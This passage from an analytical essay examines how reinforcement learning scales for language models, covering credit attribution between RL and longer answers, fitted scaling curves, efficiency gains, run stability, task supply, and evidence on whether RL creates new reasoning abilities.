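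That is a large gain for the extra training, since Ho and Berg think these reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train than their non-reasoning counterparts. But the factor of 10 includes the benefit of longer thinking. When they compared 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode off and on, training and longer thinking contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale. Each would then match the gain from about 3.2 times more pretraining compute, because 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10.

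As they acknowledge, their split attributes some of the effect of length to training. Even with thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. On Ord's MATH line, a tenfold increase in length adds about 19 points (28 ÷ log₁₀(30)), so writing two to three times as much adds 6 to 9. Without a correction for length, training would be credited with 12 to 15 of the 34 points, instead of the 6 that RL adds at equal length. This probably explains much of the disagreement, although the two estimates also use different units. Ord's is the better estimate of what RL adds at fixed length because he corrects for the difference in length.

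### Gains that belong to both

Ord's comparison leaves out a model without RL that writes long answers. The table below adds this case. All the scores are invented, but those for the other cases are set so that the gains match Ord's MATH result.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Without RL | 40 | 45 |
| With RL | 46 | 74 |

The total gain is 34 points, and the same four scores can be used to split it between RL and longer answers in three ways. If RL is counted first, it adds 6 points and length then adds 28, so RL gets 18% of the credit. If length is counted first, it adds 5 points and RL then adds 29, so RL gets 85%. Averaging the two orders gives RL 51%.

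They differ because the two changes together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. The excess, or interaction, is

74 − 46 − 45 + 40 = 23 points

These 23 points are gained only when RL and longer answers are combined. Ord counts the gain from RL first and so attributes all 23 to length, but counting the gain from length first would attribute them all to RL.

The interaction is large here because the model without RL gains only 5 points from writing more. Experiments on small models suggest that such a small gain is realistic. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model without any additional training. With 16,000 tokens available for each stretch of reasoning, the model nearly always ended its answer early, so a larger budget would have gone unused. But the same model got better results at every budget tested when it carried work from one stretch of reasoning to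 the next in a different way, so the shortfall isn't a fixed property of the model.

*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) gives more direct evidence of the interaction between RL and answer length. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by RL with a 24,000-token limit, then let it use up to 128,000 tokens per answer. A version that had only 150 RL steps with a 96,000-token limit did better, so extra length helped more once the model had been trained with it. Neither experiment can show how large the effect is in a leading model.

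How to divide the credit depends on the question. Ord's order makes sense for a company estimating the cost of serving a model, because customers get the last 28 points only if they pay for long answers. A forecaster asking what happens if RL stalls should also count the 23 joint points as at risk. Ord's 82% therefore doesn't mean that 82% of progress would continue without more RL.

### How Microsoft AI's training curve mixes the two

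The same problem affects charts that show a model improving during RL. Microsoft AI initially limited MAI-Thinking-1's attempts to 8,000 tokens, then raised the limit to 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000. A weak model rarely needs a long chain of thought, so the low early limits saved compute. The company's charts for mathematics and programming mark the limit beneath the curves, and they show scores rising as the model received both more RL and a higher token limit.

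The scoring also made long answers progressively less costly to the model. Up to the 64,000-token stage, Microsoft AI subtracted a penalty from each attempt's score:

penalty = 0.25 × share of attempts that solve the problem × length ÷ maximum length

For a problem that the model solves half the time, the penalty on an 8,000-token attempt is 0.125 when the limit is 8,000 tokens and about 0.016 when the limit is 64,000. The company dropped the penalty at the last stage.

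The limit on answer length grew 16-fold. If answers had lengthened by as much, and the inference slope Ord read off the o1 chart applied, the extra length alone would have added about 36 points. That estimate is probably too high, because the limit restricts only the longest attempts, so average length may have grown less. Testing every saved version of the model with the same limit would show how much it improved at fixed length.

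### Later models at the same budget

Ord's result compares a reasoning model with a model that had little or no reasoning training. Forecasts depend more on the gains from one reasoning model to the next. If newer models were better only because they wrote longer answers, older ones would catch up when allowed to write as much.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, from Claude Opus 4 to 4.6 and from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. On five benchmarks, every model had the same limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, counting both what it read and what it wrote. The study also used results from an overlapping set of models on hacking challenges.

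Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks, counting a task as solvable if the model succeeded in at least two separate attempts. They also solved those tasks more reliably on five benchmarks. They used fewer output tokens per solved task on four, with no significant change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. Most of the improvement therefore came from solving more tasks and failing less often, rather than from shorter solutions.

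Length still mattered, since raising the budget on FrontierMath from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 12 points on average. The two oldest models levelled off sooner than the newer ones, most of which kept improving at larger budgets. This fits the idea that newer training made longer work useful, though the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct, and in half the main runs they told the model whether each submission was correct. Scores under those rules are higher than an ordinary user would see.

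Ord had left open whether more RL would raise the curve relating scores to answer length, make it steeper, or extend it. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped models by the half-year of their release and averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. The curve rose over time, so newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens. Scores also generally peaked at higher token counts, but the slope showed no consistent trend. Each group mixes models from different companies, so the comparison tracks AI progress as a whole.

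*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) holds cost fixed instead of length. It combines benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It measures how fast scores rose, in log-odds, among models that offered the best performance for their price, with and without controlling for the cost of running the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, controlling for cost cut the yearly gain from 1.30 to 0.68, so about half the progress was associated with higher spending on answers. On the AIME, the gain fell only from 2.6 to 2.2.

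This is consistent with Ord's finding that longer answers matter most on the AIME if long answers help greatly there and later models also get better at a fixed price. The same analysis shows that, at a given date, extra spending went with a bigger improvement on the AIME than on GPQA. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL may explain the improvement at a fixed price, because it doesn't directly raise the cost of an answer.

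However, cost is an imperfect substitute for answer length, because answers can get longer without costing more when the price per token falls. A comparison at fixed cost can therefore miss some of the effect of length. The GPQA result also depends on which models are included. Among only the seven models that set new records, controlling for price made no difference.

These comparisons weaken the case for applying Ord's percentages to later models, because much of the improvement since 2025 remains when token budgets are equal. But the newer models also had better data and often different base models, so the remaining improvement can't be attributed to RL alone.

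### How long the extra cost lasts

The cost of gains that depend on long answers may fall. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at its high reasoning setting. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at its low setting. Token use fell 8.6-fold, but cost fell only roughly threefold because GPT-5.2 costs more per token. At that pace, cost would fall about fivefold over a full year.

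Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. At that rate, an answer 30 times as long would cost the same as the original answer did after about a year and a half to two years. Costs can fall as models learn to reason more concisely, smaller models learn from the output of larger ones, and each generation of chips does more work for the money.

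Other estimates vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues also find that the price falls about five- to tenfold a year, but within GPQA Diamond it fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Ruiloba Portilla estimates a median of 73-fold a year on a broader index, though his figures change greatly with the averaging method. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained on the output of larger ones, and says these small models tend to be more brittle in other uses. It also thinks there may be a minimum size below which models can't do general work well.

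Although old abilities get cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Ord's concern about the cost of each new advance therefore still applies to customers who want the newest abilities as soon as they appear, though those who can wait a year or two pay much less.

Part of the rise in cost may also come from models doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for tracking the AI's cost as a share of what a person would charge for the same work. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour, and a model does a one-hour task for $5. If its successor does a four-hour task for $20, it uses four times as much compute but still costs 5% of the human price. Developers could repeat that step many times. If the successor instead costs $200, the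 share rises to 50%, and another tenfold increase in the share would make the AI five times as expensive as a person.

Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but its charts illustrate the idea with made-up data. The distinction also doesn't explain Ord's result, because he compared models on the same questions, so the 30-fold longer chains of thought were a real increase in effort per task.

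Comparisons of late-2026 models show large savings in tokens, though not always in cost. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a combined index of benchmarks, found that GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 while using 27,000 output tokens per task to Fable's 78,000, and costing $3.26 per task to Fable's $7.63. Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol but cost about 60% more. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for Sol. If token charges make up the whole cost and both models used the same mix of token types, Astra used about a third fewer tokens than Sol.

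OpenAI reports a similar pattern on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Longer answers can't explain Astra's higher score, since it took less time. Something in the model or the software around it must have improved, though not necessarily because of RL.

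## How far better RL algorithms extend the runway

Developers can also get more from RL by finding methods that reach the same score with less compute. Microsoft AI tracks such improvements in its pretraining as an "efficiency gain", which is how many times more the old method would have to spend to match the new one. An efficiency gain of 3 is worth as much as three times the chips, so

growth in effective compute = growth in compute × growth in efficiency

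Suppose RL compute has caught up with pretraining compute and grows fourfold a year, and better methods triple its efficiency each year. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. Both rates are assumptions. The fourfold rate is the slower of Epoch AI's two figures for total training compute, and the threefold rate is a rough estimate for AI training in general. The last column below uses the earlier hypothetical curve, on which each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points.

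| Growth in RL efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a tenfold increase | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | 20 months | 9 |
| 3 times | 12 times | 11 months | 16 |
| 10 times | 40 times | 7 months | 24 |
| 250 times | 1,000 times | 4 months | 45 |

To keep up the pace of the jump from o1 to o3, developers would have to make RL 250 times more efficient every year, which means tripling its efficiency about every ten weeks.

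Efficiency was probably also improving between o1 and o3. If it was tripling each year, effective compute was growing 3,000-fold a year, and the fall to 12-fold cuts annual gains on a log-linear curve to just under a third of their previous size. Without efficiency growth, they would fall to a fifth. Steady improvement in methods therefore reduces the slowdown, but only faster improvement could prevent it. That would be hard to achieve if, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, algorithmic progress slows when compute for experiments grows more slowly.

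### A curve with a ceiling

The calculation above assumes that extra effective compute keeps helping. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues tested how long it does in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the October 2025 study that fitted S-shaped curves to RL runs. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held out 1,000 of the problems, had the model attempt each of these 16 times after every 100 training steps, and recorded the share of correct answers. They then fitted this formula:

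R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_C is the score after compute C, R_0 is the starting score, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises around that point. The formula holds for one model and one set of training problems, so scaling up means training on the same problems more times.

Suppose the score starts at 0.30, the ceiling is 0.60 and B is 1.

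| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.303 | |
| 0.1 | 0.327 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.123 |
| 10 | 0.573 | 0.123 |
| 100 | 0.597 | 0.024 |

The same tenfold increase is worth five times as much in the middle of the curve as at either end.

For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The fit put the ceiling at 0.645, and the run followed the predicted curve closely. They also fitted a power law, which researchers normally use for pretraining, to the same data. It put the ceiling at 1.0, a perfect score, although the run was levelling off near 0.65. Leaving out some of the early data lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74 but didn't change the S-curve's.

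This result supports the S-curve, but the test was easier than it sounds. With the published values of B and C_mid, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 chip-hours, so the formula predicted a further rise of at most three points. Tests on shorter runs and on a larger model also began when about 90% of the gain was complete. The study shows that the formula can locate a ceiling once a run has begun to flatten, but it doesn't show that anyone can do so while the score is still climbing steeply, which a forecaster of frontier models would need.

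### Why the middle looks straight

In the invented example, the score rises from 0.375 at a third of C_mid to 0.525 at three times C_mid. Between those points, the curve stays within 0.003 of a straight line on a logarithmic axis, a difference too small to notice in noisy data. But extending the line gives 0.61 at ten times C_mid, where the true value is 0.573, and 0.76 at a hundred times, where it is 0.597. A line fitted to the early, flat part of the curve would instead predict too little improvement.

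Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with real models in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some programming, then fitted both an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps of each run. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable, and on average each explained more than 99% of the variation. When they continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off in line with the S-curve. The quality of the earlier fits had not shown which would happen.

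Cheng, Huang and colleagues also offer a reason why both formulas work. In their mathematical model, a language model picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and RL shifts it towards strategies that succeed. They prove that an S-curve and a straight line both approximate the resulting improvement over a limited range, with an error that can grow with the square of the range's width. A good fit over a short range is therefore weak evidence that either shape continues beyond it. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) likewise derives the plateau, and the time taken to reach it, from how training proceeds rather than fitting them to data.

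The S-curve is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's charts. Under its formula, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute. B was between 1.7 and 1.9 for the main mathematics runs in Khatri and colleagues' study, so this took a 10- to 13-fold increase. Yet Ord read the o1 and o3 charts as showing a roughly straight line across a 10,000-fold increase. A single curve as steep as Khatri and colleagues' can't stay straight over that range. Either OpenAI's curves rise much more gradually, perhaps because they cover a wider variety of tasks, or OpenAI kept raising the ceiling with better base models, new tasks and longer answers. If OpenAI kept raising the ceiling, the straight line reflects repeated improvements to the method, and extending it will take more of them as well as more compute.

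### What other fitted curves show

Other studies have fitted different formulas, and they disagree about whether there is a ceiling at all. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They measured the share of test problems that each model got wrong, L, and fitted

log L = −k × log C + E

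In this formula, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error rate by a fixed proportion. If k is 0.1, for example, the cut is about 21%. The formula has no ceiling short of a perfect score. Fits to the beginning of each run predicted the later part, and fits to the smaller models predicted the largest model's results. But Khatri and colleagues' power law also matched much of their data and still missed the ceiling by a wide margin, so the good fit doesn't mean the error rate can fall to zero.

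Tan and colleagues also found that k increases with model size, so larger models learn more from each tenfold increase. They describe this with the formula k = K_max ÷ (1 + N_0 ÷ N), where N is the number of parameters, K_max is the maximum value of k, and N_0 is the model size at which k reaches half that maximum. A model with 32 billion parameters already gets most of the benefit. For the same compute, the 32-billion model initially outperformed the 72-billion one, because a smaller model can take more training steps.

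*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* varied pretraining and RL together in small chess-playing models. The runs were too short to reach a plateau. Shen, Li and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably identify the ceiling from such runs, so they fitted straight lines. The slope of these lines rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. Developers who improve pretraining may therefore also get more out of their RL compute.

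The best allocation of compute shifted towards RL as budgets grew. For the smallest chess model tested, RL's share of total compute in the best-performing runs rose from 5% to 32%. This gives some support to developers who want to keep expanding RL, but only when performance is measured by the share of problems solved at the first attempt. When the models had 16 attempts at each problem, RL added less, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

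The longest successful extrapolation comes from outside language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They compared agents level by level and converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, instead of predicting average game scores, which improve in jumps. Ratings rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, by 241 points per tenfold increase in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the standard Elo scale, an agent with a lead of that size wins about four comparisons in five. The fitted laws held at ten times the compute used to fit them, and the team then used them to plan a run at a hundred times that compute.

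An Elo rating has no maximum, so it can keep rising after a percentage score has reached 100%. Some of the disagreement over ceilings may come from the choice of measure. But Zheng and colleagues warn against expecting such laws in every RL environment. In Craftax, the best model size briefly moved in the wrong direction as compute grew, and the overall trend hid this. They link the reversal to a known problem in which learning one skill interferes with learning another.

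### Raising the ceiling or climbing faster

The effective-compute formula works for methods that reach the same ceiling sooner. Halving C_mid, for example, is equivalent to exactly doubling the compute. But no multiple of compute describes a change that raises the ceiling, because a model with a ceiling of 0.52 never reaches 0.55, however long it trains.

Khatri and colleagues compared the main design choices by changing them one at a time. The table gives the fitted ceiling for each choice where they published one. Three repeats of the same run suggest that differences below about 0.02 mean little.

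| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 0.52 to 0.61 in the first experiments | Small in the final recipe |
| A different formula for updating the model (CISPO instead of DAPO) | Large rise in the first experiments, little in the final recipe | Faster |
| Longer attempts, from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.610 to 0.645 | Slower at first |
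| Larger batches, from 768 to 2,048 attempts | 0.610 to 0.645 | Slower at first |
| A larger base model | 0.610 to 0.710 | The larger model passed the smaller one's score with a sixth of its RL compute |
| Generating attempts continuously instead of in alternating phases | Disputed within the paper | Much faster |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little | Little |

According to the abstract, the way of generating attempts mainly affects speed, but according to an appendix, it also raises the ceiling and is one of the most consequential choices. Other changes are also hard to classify as affecting speed or the ceiling. Several raised the ceiling when Khatri and colleagues added them to a basic method, but removing the same changes one at a time from the finished recipe, called ScaleRL, hardly moved it. The benefits overlap, so a developer can't add up the gains from separate papers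 to estimate total progress.

The speed differences between good methods are also modest. In the finished recipe, B was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO. If C_mid were the same for both, reaching 90% of the total gain would take about 16% more compute with DAPO than with CISPO.

Some improvements look bad in small tests. The fitted curves imply that after 4,000 chip-hours, a run with smaller batches has made about 70% of its total gain, and a run with larger batches only 15%. The larger batches eventually perform better, but a developer who compared the two only at that point would probably reject them. Finding better RL methods therefore takes long experiments, which use chips that could otherwise go to the final run.

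Faster methods can also save chip-hours without reducing the amount of computation. Continuous generation, for example, helps partly because chips spend less time idle. This saving overlaps with the gains from better chip utilisation and runs out once the chips are busy. Counting it again as an algorithmic improvement would overstate effective compute.

### Making runs last longer

Extra compute helps little if a training run collapses before using it. Khatri and colleagues' starting method became unstable after about 3,500 chip-hours. More precise arithmetic kept a run stable to about 6,000, and switching to CISPO extended that to about 7,000. The full recipe was still stable at 100,000, which let a developer use almost 30 times as much compute in one run as the starting method did.

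Microsoft AI built much of its RL method for MAI-Thinking-1 around the same problem. Two of its main fixes change GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used.

The first, adaptive entropy control, keeps the model's attempts varied. Entropy here measures how evenly the model spreads its choices over possible next tokens. If it is too low, attempts at the same problem are so alike that the model learns little from comparing them, and if it is too high, the attempts become erratic. GRPO limits how far one update can push a token's probability. Microsoft AI found that the upper limit needed careful tuning, so it made the adjustment automatic. After every step, the software compares the entropy with a target of 0.3. It loosens the upper limit slightly if entropy is too low, so that unusual tokens in successful attempts can gain more probability, and tightens the limit if entropy is too high. With Microsoft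 AI's usual settings, updates stop pushing a token up once its probability has reached between 2.5 and 5 times its earlier value.

The second fix, the outer ratio clip, limits large updates that GRPO leaves unlimited. GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the attempt. If a token from a failed attempt has since become far more likely, GRPO doesn't limit the correction, because it pushes in the right direction, but the correction can be so large that it damages the model. Microsoft AI therefore caps the ratio of the current probability to the original one at 50 in every case, which stops rare extreme updates from ruining the run without changing ordinary ones.

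When a run fails anyway, Microsoft AI restarts from a base model trained on earlier successful attempts, a step it calls self-distillation. Going back to a version saved before the collapse often didn't work, because the damage had entered the parameters many steps before the scores fell. The retrained base model doesn't have that damage. Microsoft AI found that training on attempts from several strong versions of the model worked better than using only the last version's, probably because the attempts were more varied.

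Self-distillation also matters for the runway when a developer moves to a larger base model and RL compute has to catch up again. If the saved attempts can restore most of the previous model's skill, the developer doesn't have to repeat the early part of RL training. This could save a lot of compute for companies that replace their base models often, though Microsoft AI doesn't express the saving as a multiple of compute.

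Making runs more stable stops adding to efficiency once they can last as long as the developer can afford. Larger models also bring new faults. Rishabh Agarwal, who worked on ScaleRL and is now at the start-up Periodic Labs, described some of them in a workshop talk (*The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The small numerical differences between generating and learning, which caused some of Microsoft AI's collapses, are worse in mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only part of the network. With one very large model, Kimi K2, a fault in the chip software made the mismatch four times worse. Periodic Labs and Microsoft AI both record which parts of the network the model used to generate each token and reuse them when learning from it. Some of the progress in RL engineering therefore keeps larger runs working without making them cheaper.

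### How fast RL efficiency is improving

None of the studies cited here gives a yearly rate of improvement in RL efficiency. Epoch AI thinks RL has probably become considerably more efficient since o1 and o3, largely because of better tasks, but it doesn't quantify the improvement. A proper measurement would fix the base model, the tasks and a target score, then compare how much compute each year's best methods need to reach that score.

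The comparison between ScaleRL and GRPO, which Epoch AI cited against Ord's slopes, comes closest to measuring how fast RL algorithms improve. DeepSeek published R1, which was trained with GRPO, in January 2025, and the ScaleRL study reported more than twice the slope nine months later. That improvement can't be converted into a single yearly multiplier, because the advantage of a steeper slope grows as a developer adds compute, until performance nears its ceiling. With a doubled slope, a tenfold increase in compute gains as much as a hundredfold increase did before. ScaleRL also combined methods that others had already invented, so the nine-month gap may not reflect the pace at leading companies.

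The rate of efficiency gains in pretraining is a doubtful guide to the rate in RL. RL methods for language models are younger, which could leave more easy improvements to find, so efficiency might more than triple in some years. Progress might also slow sharply once developers have fixed the obvious faults. The rate also depends on whether efficiency is measured in FLOP or training time. Microsoft AI tested an alternative pretraining design that was 94% as efficient as its chosen one in FLOP but only 73% as efficient in training time. The two measures could differ even more in RL.

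The public experiments are small, which limits what we can conclude from them about frontier models. Khatri and colleagues' longest run used 100,000 chip-hours. Microsoft AI's largest RL job, on slightly newer chips, would use that many in less than a day. Nobody outside the leading companies has shown that the same formula, or the same ranking of methods, holds for runs a hundred times longer.

Their test problems are also unusually close to the training problems. Khatri and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both took them from the same collection as the training problems. In the ScaleRL study, runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their scores on the held-out problems were still rising. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues extended their curves to a wider set of benchmarks, the forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning.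 A method that doubles efficiency on one collection of mathematics problems may therefore add much less to the general abilities that forecasters care about.

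## Whether there are enough tasks, and whether skills transfer beyond math and code

To increase RL compute tenfold, a developer needs more tasks, more attempts at each task, or longer attempts. Extra attempts at the same tasks eventually teach the model little, and longer attempts help only on tasks hard enough to need them. Forecasts of continued gains therefore assume that developers can find enough suitable tasks. They also assume that training on those tasks improves a model at other work, because most published RL training uses math and code, while the forecasts are about AI in general.

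The number of tasks needed depends on how well skills transfer. Suppose a developer wants to improve a model at 44 occupations, and building the environments for each one costs $20 million. (An environment is a task, the setting in which the model attempts it, and a way of scoring the attempt.) If training on one occupation helped just as much with ten others, four sets of environments would cover all 44 for $80 million. If nothing transferred, the developer would need 44 sets, for $880 million, and would have to replace them as the model mastered them. The speed at which people can build environments might then limit RL before compute did.

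### The supply of useful tasks

A group of attempts at a task teaches the model nothing if they all succeed or all fail, so a task's value depends on how often the model solves it. With 16 attempts per group, a task that the model solves 10% of the time produces both successes and failures in 81% of groups. This falls to 15% for a task it solves 1% of the time, and to under 2% for one it solves 0.1% of the time. The percentages are the same for tasks that the model fails 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the time. As the model improves, harder tasks become the useful ones, and the developer needs a steady supply of them.

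Tasks are easiest to supply for code. SemiAnalysis describes a public pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed changes to open-source software and produced 21,336 usable tasks, a yield of less than 5%. Another method creates tasks by having a language model plant bugs in working programs. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, divided evenly among those tasks, would come to about 215 per task. A hundred times as many attempts would come to more than 21,000 per task, and the model would probably have learned all it could from most of the tasks long before reaching that number.

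Tasks outside math and code take more manual work to create. In January 2026 SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments. A copy of a website for training agents often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. Those copies cost only millions of dollars in total and can be reused for later models. Experts who write tasks, solutions and marking schemes cost more. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge, one of the largest suppliers of such experts, has annual revenue of about $1 billion. That is roughly twice what Denain and Wu's estimates imply OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, though Surge has many customers and also sells other kinds of data. No developer has published its total spending on environments.

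Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* counts compute among the "non-scarce inputs" to RL, which implies that something else is scarce, probably good tasks. Epoch AI credits them with much of the improvement in RL's efficiency since o1, and DeepSeek put most of its effort on V4.1 Flash into producing them. A developer with plenty of chips may now gain more from better tasks than from more RL compute.

### Whether RL adds abilities or only brings them out

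If RL mostly elicits abilities the base model already has, as Nesov thought possible, even an unlimited supply of tasks would help only up to a point. The best-known evidence for this view is a Tsinghua University study, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images.

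They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The RL-trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

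An invented test with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. RL raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained model averages 45% and the base model 10.5%. With eleven or more attempts, the base model is ahead, because it has usually solved A by then and has a growing chance of having solved B. With 256 attempts it averages 96%, while the RL-trained model can never exceed 50%.

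Yue and colleagues also followed one 7-billion-parameter model during RL on competition mathematics. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved.

| RL steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
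| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

First-attempt accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the number of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell. Between steps 150 and 450, first-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones.

Other tests gave similar results. On the 2024 AIME, an RL-trained model could solve 19 of the 30 problems, all of them among the 23 that its base model could solve. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's answers in a test on only two problems. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution for most of them. The pattern was also the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests. By contrast, a model trained on R1's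 worked solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

Nesov suggested that the base model's score at the crossover might be a ceiling for the RL-trained model, however long training continues. The crossover came somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. It barely moved when Yue and colleagues changed the RL algorithm, and it came after fewer attempts with more training. Base models are still unreliable after 400 attempts on many important tasks, so Nesov thought such a ceiling would be "crippling".

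Elicitation could still produce large gains before reaching a limit. In the table, the trained model solves 28% of new problems on the first attempt, while the base model solves 69% within 256 attempts. If RL could make all of those solutions reliable, the first-attempt score would more than double. Further gains would then require a better base model.

But the study is weak evidence for a permanent ceiling. The longest run in the table used about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total, and Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually beat the base model. Pass@k also has no natural limit on the number of attempts. With enough of them, a base model would produce almost any answer by chance, so the test can't distinguish what the model rarely does from what it can't do. A model that goes from succeeding once in 10,000 attempts to nine times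 in ten has gained a new ability for any practical purpose.

### Where RL produced new abilities

Later experiments used problems that the starting model almost never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language based on Manufactoria, an old puzzle game, so that no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model solved none, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary pass-or-fail RL did not improve the model, because every attempt failed and so none earned a reward.

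Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This raised the share of fully correct programs only slightly, to less than 1%, but that was enough for the model to start learning. After they switched back to pass-or-fail scoring, the success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, so a run stopped after 400 of them would have looked like a failure. Then the rate suddenly climbed, and the trained model solved essentially the whole family.

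The method didn't work on a harder family of puzzles. The choice of practice tasks also mattered. Practice on pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for the target family, which also involves finding patterns, but practice on equally difficult number puzzles did not. A developer therefore needs practice tasks that are the right difficulty and also prepare the model for the hard tasks.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, had even more control because they pretrained their own small model on a game of rewriting strings of symbols. The pretraining data contained only single steps, and the harder test problems were too long to solve one step at a time within the token limit. On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the pretrained model never succeeded in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved such problems within 16 attempts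 by combining several steps into valid shortcuts. The shortcuts started to spread around training iteration 5,000 and became more common than single steps at about 12,500.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with a 4-billion-parameter language model that simplified logic circuits. They gave it 40 problems at each of four levels, all too long for single steps. Before RL, the model rarely solved any of them within 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at the respective levels within 16 attempts. It also learned to apply a shortcut that training had never required, and did so correctly on 7 of 9 circuits.

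Pretraining still mattered because it supplied the parts that RL put together. In the symbol game, the shortcuts appeared reliably only when the pretraining data contained enough chains of consecutive simplifications. The same number of scattered simplifications didn't help. RL can build procedures that the base model doesn't use, but a poor base model may still limit what RL can achieve.

Results on existing benchmarks are mixed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave their mathematics-trained model and its base model up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained model mostly solved fewer mathematics problems at least once than the base model did. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%. When they sorted answers by strategy, they found that RL cut the average number of different strategies per question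 from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model lacked those strategies.

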